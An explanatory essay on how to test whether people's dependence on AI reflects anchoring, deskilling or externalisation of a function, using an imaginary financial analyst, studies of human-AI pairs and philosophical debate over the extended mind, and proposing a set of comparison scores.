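# Anchoring, deskilling or externalisation: how to test what human dependence on AI consists of

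## Dependence on AI and three ways to explain it

Dependence on AI means that a person's performance or judgement varies with whether an AI is available or with what it says, whatever the cause. People who have worked with AI for some time often do worse when they lose access to it, or keep holding its views, and there are three main explanations. They may be anchoring on the AI's answers, which means staying too close to them. They may have lost skill, which researchers call deskilling. Or they may now share with the AI a function they used to perform alone, which is called externalisation.

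An imaginary financial analyst has drafted her quarterly company reports with a language model for a year. One morning the service is down, so she writes the report alone. It takes her most of the day instead of two hours, and her editor finds more mistakes than usual.

Anchoring would explain this. She no longer has the model, but she still has a year of its drafts and remembers them. She starts from last quarter's revenue forecast, which the model produced, and adjusts it only a little, although the company has since lost its largest customer. Deskilling would also explain it. A year ago she built such forecasts from the accounts, but she hasn't done it since and has become slow and careless at it. Externalisation would explain it too. She may be exactly as good at forecasting as she was a year ago, but she has rearranged her work so that she frames the question, the model gathers information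 and writes a draft, and she corrects it. Without the model, her process lacks the gathering and drafting steps.

In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) ask whether the human has changed or is only missing a useful outside resource. A worse result after the resource is gone is not, by itself, evidence that using it did any damage.

Such an outage occurred in November 2025, when a failure at the network company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as background to a staged outage, in which ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, most of them students, worked without the models for four consecutive days and kept a diary. The participants found web searches laborious, put tasks off, misjudged how long things would take and settled for rougher writing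 than they normally accepted. All of them said that using the models had held back their skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The researchers instead took the disrupted work as evidence that people had rebuilt their routines around the tool, and they warn against treating it as skill loss. Both readings remain possible because nobody graded the participants' work, either with the models or without them.

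### Anchoring

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked about a quantity such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Each volunteer said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then moved up or down from that number to give an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. The volunteers had watched the wheel spin and could tell that the number was meaningless, yet a 55-point difference in that number shifted the median estimate by 20 points. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

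The starting value can also be one the person produces. In the same article, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that partial result. Similarly, a figure the analyst half-remembers from an earlier session with an AI can anchor her even when the AI isn't on the screen.

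A wheel of fortune should have no influence on a judgement, but an AI's answer usually carries some information, so ignoring it is also a mistake. Anchoring therefore has to mean that a judgement stays too close to a value or answer the person saw beforehand, *given how informative that value or answer is*. Suppose the analyst would have forecast 4% growth by herself and the model's forecast is 10%. If neither tends to forecast too high or too low, and their errors are independent and about equally large, her best forecast is the average, 7%. Moving three points from her own view to reach it is not anchoring. Writing 9% would be anchoring, unless the model's record is much better than hers, in which case 9% may be about right.

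Anchoring can show up as carry-over, where the AI's characteristic errors reappear in judgements that people later make without it. If the model used to overrate the growth of young companies, and the analyst makes the same error on the day of the outage, the match is probably not a coincidence.

### Deskilling, and skills that people never had

Deskilling is a lasting fall in what a person can do unaided, relative to a comparable history without the AI. The fall has to last because anyone may do worse for the first hour after going back to unaided work. The comparison is needed because people's skills change even without AI. If the analyst has colleagues who did the same work over the same year without AI, their record can serve as the comparison. If they improved while her unaided work stayed the same, her skill has fallen relative to theirs. If they got worse as much as she did, perhaps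 because the accounting rules changed, the AI did not cause her decline.

People can also lose some skills while keeping others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a pattern that Casner and colleagues reported in aviation in 2014, in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact while their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next declined. Similarly, an analyst could keep writing clean spreadsheet formulas but lose the ability to notice when a figure looks wrong.

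During an AI outage, someone who has lost a skill looks the same as someone who never learned it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling. Deskilling is the decay of an ability the learner once had. Never-skilling occurs when AI does the task during the period in which the learner would have acquired the ability. One of the Korean students fits the second description, since she had never done her coding tasks without ChatGPT and doubted that she could.

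A tester has to treat these cases differently. An experienced analyst's work can be compared with work from before the AI arrived. A graduate who joined the firm afterwards has no such earlier work, so her scores will show no fall, and a tester can detect a missing skill only by comparing her with peers who trained without AI. *AI as Teammate* conjectures that never-skilling is the harder of the two to notice for this reason, and adds that there is still no direct evidence of it in clinical trainees.

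Some missing skills may do no harm. The same paper borrows an example from Ke and colleagues of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread, and who never learned to operate without it and don't need to. The example overstates the case a little, since surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery partway through an operation, but the general point holds for plenty of office work.

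*AI as Teammate* also describes mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up wrong ideas from the AI's output and keeps them. Mis-skilling is easy to confuse with anchoring because in both cases the AI's errors appear in the person's own work. But someone who has learned a false rule will apply it to new cases, including ones for which the AI never gave an answer.

### Cognitive offloading

Anchoring and deskilling are both faults in the analyst's own work. Externalisation need not be a fault, and everyday cognitive offloading helps show why. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as physical action that makes a task less demanding by changing what it requires of the mind. Its examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. In work with AI, offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands.

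Offloading is not harmful in itself, and some of its benefits are well documented. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* reviews several experiments. Storm and Stone found that people who could save a list of words on a computer had less interference from it when they learned a new list. Gilbert found that external reminders helped people remember to do things, and that people used reminders more as the task got harder. However, *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that offloading improved performance but also diminished memory.

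The literature is fairly cautious about how far this downside extends. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, reads recent reviews as showing that people who repeatedly hand an activity to AI may fail to acquire or maintain the skill for that activity. The reviews do not support claims of a general cognitive decline. The analyst has plainly offloaded her drafting, but that is very little evidence of whether she has anchored, lost skill, or done neither.

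### Externalisation

The philosophical argument for externalisation goes back to Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They start with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the head takes about 1,000. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen, often just to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that this turning would count as part of thinking if it happened inside the skull, and they see no good reason to deny that it is thinking because it happens outside. On their account, the person and the device form a "coupled system", and removing the device will lower the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. This makes it hard to diagnose deskilling from an outage, because their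 account also predicts a drop in performance.

Their best-known example is about memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. If someone takes the notebook away, Otto can't find the museum because he is missing the part of his memory that held the address. It would be strange to say that he can't find it because the notebook weakened his skills.

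Four features make the example persuasive:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He endorses it automatically when he reads it.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there. (Clark and Chalmers are unsure that this one is necessary.)

For a heavy user, an AI service meets the first two conditions. Occasional outages don't matter much, since Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower and Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps. The analogy is weaker for endorsement. Otto accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but the analyst has never checked a forecast that the model generated ten seconds ago. If she endorses it automatically, a psychologist would see a possible sign of anchoring. The same habit of trust can therefore count as evidence of either anchoring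 or externalisation. Deciding between them requires examining the quality of the joint work to find out whether the trust is justified.

Clark has since applied the idea to current AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this changes how to think about AI's threats and promises. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he expects people to get used to extending their minds with more personalised AI, provided that the information stored outside is properly integrated with what the biological core knows. If he is right, unaided performance is not the only legitimate benchmark, a view for which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite him.

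*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts Clark's view with a weaker one, embedded cognition, whose supporters deny that anything in the environment is literally part of the mind. A tester can set this dispute aside and define externalisation by results: the person and the AI now perform together a function that the person used to perform alone, and they perform it no worse.

A different objection does affect the test. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that generative AI is likely to substitute for students' own thinking. The results may then be excellent without being joint in any real sense. This is replacement, where the AI does the task and the person adds nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, illustrate the difference with translation. Someone who feeds a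 text to a machine translator and accepts whatever comes out has outsourced the job. But a person who knows a little of both languages can work through the text with the translator, learn where it fails and correct the sentences that make no sense, and may end up with a better translation than either could produce alone.

The share of steps the AI carries out is a poor guide to which of these is happening. As Ru points out, a person can let an AI retrieve, calculate and write while still deciding what the problem is, what counts as evidence and when to stop. Someone else may do much of the work by hand but follow the AI's framing throughout.

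### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Education researchers drew a closely related distinction long before language models. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while people work with it, from effects *of* a technology, which carry over to their later work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates this with a pianist who plays more rhythmically while a metronome is ticking, but who may or may not keep better rhythm once it is off. Salomon and his co-authors thought that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages, and they asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system. They had beneficial lasting effects in mind, but the distinction applies equally to harmful ones such as deskilling.

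Effects with the AI appear in coupled performance, which is how well the person and the AI do when working together. Effects of the AI appear in unaided performance, which is how well the person does with no AI available. A tester also needs to measure AI-alone performance, which is how well the AI does on the same tasks with no human contribution, because a language model, unlike a simpler tool such as a metronome, can do a whole task itself, such as writing a report. If coupled performance is no better than AI-alone performance, the person may be adding nothing.

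Suppose the analyst's reports scored 70 out of 100 before she had the AI and score 85 with it. If she scores 70 again during the outage, she has lost only the benefit of the AI, which is consistent with externalisation. If she scores 60, she is doing worse than before she had the AI, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call atrophy. But even a 60 doesn't prove that she has lost skill. The ten points below her original score could come from anchoring on an old draft, or from the lowered standards that Oh and colleagues observed in people who knew the tool would be back in a few days. A 70 doesn't rule out harm from the AI either, if colleagues who worked without it have meanwhile improved to 76.

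Externalisation and deskilling can also both be true of the same analyst, since externalisation concerns what she and the AI achieve together and deskilling concerns what she can do alone. Her score during the outage is evidence only about deskilling, which is why Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, wants tests to also measure the person and the AI together.

### Choosing a remedy

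If the analyst is anchoring, the thing to change is the order of work. She should write down her own forecast before she opens the model's, and stop starting each quarter from an old AI draft. If she has lost skill, she needs practice, for instance one report a month from the raw accounts with the AI switched off. *AI as Teammate* considers reinstating the displaced practice the most straightforward remedy, at least in principle, for any of the skill failures it describes. (A graduate who never had the skill needs teaching first.)

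If she has externalised the function, her employer should make sure the AI is available when she needs it, by signing up a second supplier or keeping a model on the firm's own machines. According to New Scientist, Clark doesn't regard offloading as inherently good or bad, but he worries about how vulnerable people become if power cuts or cyberattacks take online services away.

Applying the wrong remedy costs money and can make things worse. A second supplier doesn't help an analyst who anchors, because she will still have AI numbers to stay too close to. Monthly reports without AI waste twelve days a year if her unaided skill is fine. The most dangerous error is probably to mistake lost skill for externalisation, because an AI can be wrong as well as unavailable, and somebody has to notice when it is wrong. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) studies firms that need human skill for when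 the AI fails, and it counts maintaining that skill as an expense. When a firm keeps a worker involved who is less accurate than the AI, she goes on learning, but the firm's output in the meantime is worse than the AI would deliver alone. The firm has good reason to accept that loss if its analysts are losing a skill it will need when the AI fails, but the loss is hard to justify otherwise.

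## What each explanation predicts, and how far one proposed test goes

To choose between these remedies, the analyst's employer needs a test whose result depends on which explanation is true. Zhao proposes one as part of a framework called gradual cognitive externalisation. Its central idea is that an AI system that accompanies someone for long enough can become part of that person's thinking rather than just a model of it. This claim goes further than defining externalisation by results.

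### Zhao's three criteria

For Zhao, an AI becomes part of someone's thinking only if it meets three criteria at once:

- Bidirectional adaptation: the person and the AI adapt to each other. Zhao measures this by mutual information, which is high when one party's outputs reveal a lot about the other's. The level between two people who work together on the same task serves as the threshold.
- Functional equivalence: the AI performs the function almost as well as the person did at the start, within a tolerance δ that depends on the domain. In Zhao's example, people predict their own next-day scheduling decisions with 75% accuracy and δ is 8%, so the AI has to reach 69%. It must also cope with new inputs, and its internal structure must correspond to the person's own preferences or knowledge.
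- Causal coupling: if an experimenter intervenes to change the AI's state, the person's later outputs change too. The influence has to be personal, so the same intervention must affect this user differently from other users.

Otto's notebook fails this test because it doesn't adapt to its owner. Zhao places notebooks at the lowest of five levels of integration and counts them as tools. In this scheme, integration begins at the level of coding assistants such as Copilot.

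The criteria are less good at excluding anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune causally influenced the volunteers' estimates, and it fails Zhao's criterion only because the influence wasn't personal. But a model that has stored a year of the analyst's forecasts will give her numbers that it wouldn't give anyone else, and she can anchor on those. Mutual information doesn't help much either. It is the same in both directions, so we can't tell from a high value who has adapted to whom.

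Zhao accepts that the evidence for externalisation so far may reflect anchoring or deskilling. He cites work by Jakesch and colleagues in which opinionated language models shifted the views of people who wrote with them. Zhao also lists worse performance after separation as a sign of integration. The analyst's bad morning fits that description, but any of the three explanations could account for it.

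### The rule as a table

Zhao's rule for separating the explanations concerns novel challenges. Under externalisation, the person and the AI together do at least as well as the person did alone at baseline, before the AI arrived. Under deskilling, the person alone and the pair both get worse. (A tester has to decide whether the tasks should be novel to the person, to the AI or to both, since an AI that has practised them may carry a person who hasn't.)

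Each kind of performance can hold or fall relative to that baseline, which gives four combinations:

| | Coupled performance holds | Coupled performance falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided performance holds** | No prediction | No prediction |
| **Unaided performance falls** | Externalisation | Deskilling |

Strictly speaking, the externalisation half of the rule does not cover unaided performance, but it belongs in the bottom row because the rule is meant to explain why someone does worse alone.

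Anchoring doesn't correspond to any single cell. Suppose the analyst forecasts as well as ever when she works alone, but stays too close to the model's numbers when she has them. If the model's forecasts for her companies are poor, she falls in the top right cell. If they are good, staying too close does little harm and she falls in the top left. If she also starts from old AI drafts she remembers during an outage, her unaided work suffers and she moves to the bottom row, where the rule would classify her as a case of externalisation or deskilling.

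The table also shows that "holds" is a weak requirement. The test compares the pair's performance with what the person once achieved alone, so if the analyst's baseline is 70, the pair could fall from 85 to 72 and still pass.

### Five scores and their predicted signs

A tester can do better with two groups of people. One group has worked with the AI for some time. The other has a comparison history, which here means the same work over the same period without AI. Everyone takes the test both unaided and with the AI, on comparable tasks, and the AI also does the tasks alone. This yields five scores:

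- H_c is the unaided score of the group without an AI history.
- H_a is the unaided score of the group with one.
- C_c is the coupled score of the group without an AI history, whose members get the AI for the test.
- C_a is the coupled score of the group with one.
- A is the score of the AI alone.

The explanations predict how these scores differ. In the table below, 0 means a difference too small to matter, that is, one within an equivalence margin fixed in advance.

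| Contrast | Externalisation | Deskilling | Anchoring | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_a − H_a (what losing the AI costs now) | + | Usually + | + if the AI is mostly right, − if mostly wrong | Sign of A − H_a |
| H_a − H_c (what the history did to the person) | 0, or − if the person has also lost skill | − | 0, or − if the AI's errors carry over | 0 or − |
| C_a − C_c (what the history did to the pair) | 0 or + | −, or 0 if the AI covers the lost skill | 0, or either sign if the history changed how closely people follow the AI | Sign of A − C_c |
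| C_a − H_c (whether the pair beats unaided people) | 0 or + | Either | Either | Sign of A − H_c |
| C_a − A (whether the person adds anything) | + | Either | Either | 0 |

The first row, which corresponds to an outage, is nearly useless for diagnosis because most of its entries are positive. The second row is the natural place to look for deskilling, although carry-over or a lack of effort can produce the same minus sign. In the replacement column, the person adds nothing by definition, so C_a equals A, and A can take the place of C_a in every row.

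Anchoring has no reliable sign in any row, because whether it raises or lowers a score depends on whether the AI's answers are right. It also doesn't require a history of use, since Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers anchored on a number they had only just seen. If newcomers stay as close to the AI's answers as long-time users do, anchoring affects C_a and C_c equally and the difference between them is zero.

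Averages can hide how strongly an AI's advice influences people. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people did sentiment classification or logical reasoning tasks. Those with AI help saw its advice and explanations but couldn't discuss them with it. On average, they did better than both unaided people and the AI alone, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than unaided people.

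Even this pattern doesn't prove anchoring, because a person who gives good advice exactly the weight it deserves will also do worse when the advice is wrong. To establish anchoring, a tester has to show that people moved further towards the AI than its record justified, and they may move less. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 643 people answering multiple-choice questions gave a chatbot's information about a quarter of the weight a perfectly rational person would have given it. Their answers varied with what the AI told them, so they depended on it in the broad sense, but their error was the opposite of anchoring.

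### How a strong AI passes the rule alone

Suppose the analyst now pastes the accounts into the model and sends her editor its output unchanged. The pair's score is then A. If A is higher than her old unaided score, this counts as externalisation under Zhao's rule, although she has contributed nothing.

Zhao's criteria make this outcome likely. Functional equivalence requires the AI to come within δ of the person's starting level, on new inputs as well as familiar ones. A user who only copies the output of an AI that meets this criterion will therefore pass the rule, or miss by no more than δ. The rule can then fail only if the person makes the AI's answers worse or the novel tasks are harder for the AI than the criterion allows. The first would be a strange way to detect deskilling, since a deskilled person who copies everything would pass.

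The published experiments suggest that human-AI pairs usually outperform unaided people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs had a large advantage over unaided people when the AI was the stronger party, but no such advantage when the human was stronger.

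The results varied widely between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace. The analysis also doesn't cover long-term effects such as skill retention. For a tester, the more useful finding is probably that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. The others couldn't have detected replacement.

The contrast C_a − A is the remedy, although it is harder to measure than it looks. Riedl and Weidmann analysed the same dataset as Kong and colleagues, ChatBench, in which people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Unaided people got 55.5% right, and the model GPT-4o alone got 71% right. Riedl and Weidmann compared averages and found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues fitted a model of how people weigh evidence and concluded that GPT-4o alone was more accurate than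 the pair. Two careful analyses of the same data therefore disagree about the sign of C − A. A tester should decide how to measure and compare these scores before seeing the data, and be wary of reading much into a small difference.

The weaker model in the same dataset, Llama-3.1-8B, gives a clearer case. It got only 39% right alone, well below the typical person, yet people who worked with it improved by about 16 percentage points, which they can't have done by copying all its answers. They also did better than their own unaided baseline on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. By contrast, people in the Bansal experiment, who couldn't question the AI, gained almost entirely by deferring to it when it was right.

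The last row of the table can show a zero even when the person is active. For example, an analyst might correct ten of the model's mistakes and spoil ten of its correct answers. This still meets the definition of replacement, because she adds nothing to the overall result, but the remedy is different. She has useful knowledge and needs to learn when to apply it, while an analyst who copies everything may have no reason to be involved. Comparing the AI's answer with the final answer on each task will distinguish the two cases.

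### When the person loses skill but the pair does not

Zhao's rule treats externalisation and deskilling as alternatives, so it doesn't allow for both to apply to the same analyst. For example, an analyst may no longer be able to build a forecast from raw accounts, but the model does that step and she contributes her knowledge of which customers are about to leave. H_a is then below H_c because she has lost a skill, while C_a equals C_c because the pair's performance hasn't suffered. An employer applying the rule would correctly conclude that the pair is fine, but would also wrongly rule out deskilling.

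How often a person can lose a skill without the person and AI together performing worse depends on how much unaided ability matters when people work with AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimated this from 667 people who answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot. Ability alone and ability with AI were distinct, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which allows a more precise estimate. A given advantage in unaided ability was worth about half as much with AI as without it (0.46 against 1.00, in log-odds of a correct answer).

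If losing skill has the same effect as never having had it, the pair's performance will therefore fall a bit less than half as much as the person's unaided performance. The study didn't test that assumption, because it compared people of different ability and didn't follow anyone whose ability declined. Both chatbots are also old by now, and a stronger AI might make up for more of what a person has lost. Still, the estimate suggests that a loss that is obvious in unaided work may be too small to notice in joint work. An effect half as large takes about four times as many participants to detect, if scores vary equally in both conditions, so a small study that finds a fall in H_a but not in C_a has not shown that the pair is unharmed.

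The choice of comparison matters here as well. Zhao compares the pair with the person's old unaided score. Call that score H_0, and suppose that both groups started at the same level. The difference then breaks up into three parts:

C_a − H_0 = (C_a − C_c) + (C_c − H_c) + (H_c − H_0)

The first bracket is the effect of the person's AI history on the pair's performance. The second is how much the AI helps somebody without such a history, and the third is how much unaided performance would have changed anyway over the period. A strong AI makes the second bracket large, which can easily hide a negative first bracket. If the AI adds 20 points for anyone who uses it, an analyst whose history lowers the pair's score by 10 points still passes Zhao's rule comfortably.

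C_a − C_c avoids this, because both groups use the same AI on the same tasks at the same time. Zhao doesn't propose this contrast. It is an inference that extends to a pair the reasoning of Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, who recommend comparing one history with another instead of comparing a person before and after.

The contrast also helps avoid blaming a person for a change in the AI. In Kong and colleagues' model, a better AI can make a human-AI pair less accurate. The worker and the AI each hold evidence, some of it shared. A worker who treats all the AI's evidence as new counts the shared part twice and gives too little weight to what only she knows. If she gives the AI full weight, improving it can reduce the pair's accuracy once she already holds more than half of its evidence, because a more capable AI then mostly gives her more to count twice. If the analyst's firm bought a stronger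 model that relied heavily on the filings she reads anyway, their joint forecasts could get worse without any change in her. That would look like deskilling if her score were compared only with last year's. Colleagues in the comparison group who used the new model would probably have the same problem, so C_a − C_c would stay near zero.

A year with the model may weaken the analyst's forecasting skill but also teach her when to distrust the model and how to question it. C_a − C_c measures only the net effect. A difference of zero is good news for an employer who cares about the joint work, but it could mean either that the year had no effect or that a loss and a gain cancelled out, and H_a − H_c is needed to tell which. Giving the comparison group some training with the model before the test reduces the problem, because newcomers then lose fewer points through clumsy use of it.

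### Whether a coupled tool is part of the mind

Externalisation predicts that the pair will outscore both the unaided person and the AI alone, and that the person's history will not lower the pair's score. If the scores match this prediction and the three criteria also hold, Zhao concludes that the AI has become part of the person's cognitive architecture. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, deny that such a conclusion follows from coupling.

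They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to conclude that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. As a counterexample, they note that the nerve cells leading to a muscle make it contract but aren't part of the muscle. They argue that whether something is part of the mind depends on the nature of the thing itself, so anyone who wants to extend the mind needs a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive.

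Adams and Aizawa offer such an account. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process involving non-derived content, that is, representations whose meaning doesn't come from a social convention. A thought about a tree, unlike a stop sign, doesn't depend on people agreeing what it means. They accept that such processes could in principle occur outside the brain, but think the evidence shows that they don't. They argue that computers, cameras and DVD players process information differently from brains, which is why a brain can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car while these devices can't.

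That last piece of evidence is weaker now that AI systems do all three, so the argument has less force against a language model than it had against a notebook. It still has some force, because two systems can do the same task by different processes, and philosophers still disagree about whether a language model's representations have any meaning of their own.

Clark answered Adams and Aizawa with a parody of their joke, pointing out that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, yet nobody concludes that it isn't part of the monkey's mind. On his account, coupling is supposed to make an object part of a cognitive system, not cognitive in itself. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, goes further by accepting the charge of inferring constitution from coupling and defending the inference. The nerve and the muscle are both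 parts of one neuromuscular system, and she argues that one should find the boundaries of a cognitive system by looking for the right kind of coupling.

Zhao's reply starts from functionalism, the view that a mental function is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. Zhao doesn't consider coupling alone sufficient. A thermostat adapts to a house and affects it in return, but it doesn't achieve functional equivalence because it can't deal with anything outside its operating range. Zhao considers the strongest challenge to be that a very accurate model of the weather is still not weather, so a very accurate model of a person's thinking may not be thinking. Zhao answers that a weather model is outside the atmosphere, while the AI is inside the loop that produces the person's next thought.

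Zhao argues that any further ingredient critics might claim real cognition has either makes no difference to behaviour, and so plays no functional role, or does make a difference, in which case the AI will eventually learn it. On this view, critics who can't name an observable property that distinguishes the coupled system from a genuine extension of the mind have no remaining objection.

Zhao's challenge works well against someone who believes in an ingredient with no effects, but Adams and Aizawa point to how the brain processes information, which psychologists can observe. Human short-term memory, for example, holds a string of about five to seven letters, and Adams and Aizawa think findings like this should guide what counts as memory. Piredda objects that an animal whose memory has different limits would then have no memory at all, which seems wrong. She may be right, but the property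 is still observable, so Adams and Aizawa can answer Zhao's challenge. Zhao concedes that readers who reject functionalism will reject the framework too.

Performance scores can't resolve this disagreement, because they fit Clark's view and its weaker rival, embedded cognition, equally well. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, discusses Daniel Dennett's example of elderly people who manage well at home, where landmarks and reminders keep their routines going, but not in an institution. Dennett describes the move as separating them from large parts of their minds. Rupert thinks it is enough to say that they have lost their reminders, and that we should prefer the more conservative description when both explain the facts. Under either description, they do equally badly after the move.

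The same holds for the analyst and all five of her scores. In *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension*, Hvorecký and Miłkowski argue more generally that a tool a person uses to reach a goal has the same causal effect whether a theorist counts it as part of the environment or part of the mind, so evidence about causes can't favour either label. They think theorists can still choose between the views on grounds such as simplicity and generality, and that extended cognition does rather poorly on these. Sprevak (2010), in *Inference to the hypothesis of extended cognition*, is more sceptical, and argues that the extended view's usefulness to cognitive science is no guide to whether it is true.

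*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes changing a model's memory or training to see whether the person's reasoning changes, then changing the person's goals or prompts to see whether the model's outputs and internal dynamics change. But an ordinary conversation could pass both checks, and so could one in which the person anchors on the model's answer. The proposal therefore also requires high integration on several other dimensions. Adams and Aizawa could accept every result and still describe the interaction as coupling rather than extended cognition.

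Zhao would still give up the framework's central assumption for a domain if an AI matched someone on practised tasks but failed on related ones that the person finds easy. Good scores can't establish the stronger claim, because Adams and Aizawa never denied that people do better with tools than without them. If the analyst and the model together outperform either alone, and she can't match that result without it, her employer has reason to consider a second supplier, whether the model is part of her mind or just a very good tool.

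## Choosing whom to compare with whom

During an outage, the analyst's employer can measure only C_a − H_a, the drop in her score when she loses the model. That drop can't reveal lost skill, because losing a useful tool would lower her score anyway. To find out whether the year with the model reduced her skill, the employer has to estimate H_a − H_c, the difference between her unaided score and that of people who spent the year differently.

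### The aided–unaided gap and the effect of a history

The gap between a person's scores with and without the model can differ greatly from the loss of skill. Suppose the analyst scores 85 with the model and 70 without it, and colleagues who never had it also score 70. Her gap is 15 points and her loss is zero. A second analyst, who makes little use of the model, scores 68 with it and 64 without it. His gap is 4 points, but he is 6 points behind the same colleagues. The gap also depends on the AI. If the firm buys a better model and the first analyst's aided score rises to 92, her gap grows to 22 points although nothing about her has changed.

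They can even point in opposite directions. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the AI. When it was down, agents who had worked with it seem to have kept part of that gain. Their performance therefore fell when they lost the AI, but working with it had probably made them better at the job.

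Anderson and Zaza (2026) have a name for one thing a large gap can indicate. They speak of "fluent dependence" when AI-assisted output meets the standards for good work although the person has not developed the ability that the output appears to demonstrate. To detect it, they propose giving people paired tasks, some with AI and some without. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues accept this as a check on what aided work reveals about a person's present ability, but they separate it from the effect of a history. In their notation, the gap is

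D = Y(AI) − O(withdrawn),

where Y is the score with AI and O the score after the tester withdraws it. The effect of a history is

ΔO = E[O(Γ) − O(Γᶜ)],

where Γ is one history of working with AI, Γᶜ is the comparison history, and E is an average over people. Both terms in the second formula are unaided scores, so the help that the AI gives during the test drops out.

D matters to a professor who grades essays written at home or to an employer who hires from a portfolio, because both want to know what the person can do alone now.

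Even D is hard to measure with the records schools and firms happen to keep. A pilot analysis of such records in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the pilot couldn't show that AI caused the gap. The paper recommends supervised unaided tests on the same topics as the aided work, designed for the comparison from the start.

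### Four possible baselines

**The person's own past.** Many firms have old work on file, and comparing people with themselves removes stable differences in talent. But the change that would have happened anyway, H_c − H_0, distorts this comparison just as it distorts Zhao's. Practice makes that change positive, which can hide a loss, while forgetting makes it negative. If analysts value a bankrupt company only once every few years, their skill at it fades whether or not they use AI, and in a before-and-after comparison that decline will look like an effect of the AI.

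Testing only people whose recent work looked bad creates a further problem for a firm, because some of them just had a bad month and will do better next time whatever happens (statisticians call this regression to the mean).

If people are assigned at random to an AI group or a control group, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. This is the best protection against selection, but few employers will withhold a useful tool from half their staff for a year, so randomised experiments tend to be short. If the control group practises the task by hand while the other group watches an AI do it, the experiment measures the combined effect of AI and missed practice.

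Randomisation protects the comparison only as long as people stay in the study. An experiment by Corbett and Tangen, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, started with 125 people in each of three groups, all of whom held a misconception about psychology. One group discussed the misconception with an AI that tried to correct it, another had a neutral conversation with an AI, and a third read a textbook passage. Two months later, 88% of the correction group, 80% of the neutral conversation group and 92% of the textbook group were still taking part. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, the groups no longer matched. Using AI could itself make people drop out, since *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people gave up more often after losing an AI they had used for about ten minutes.

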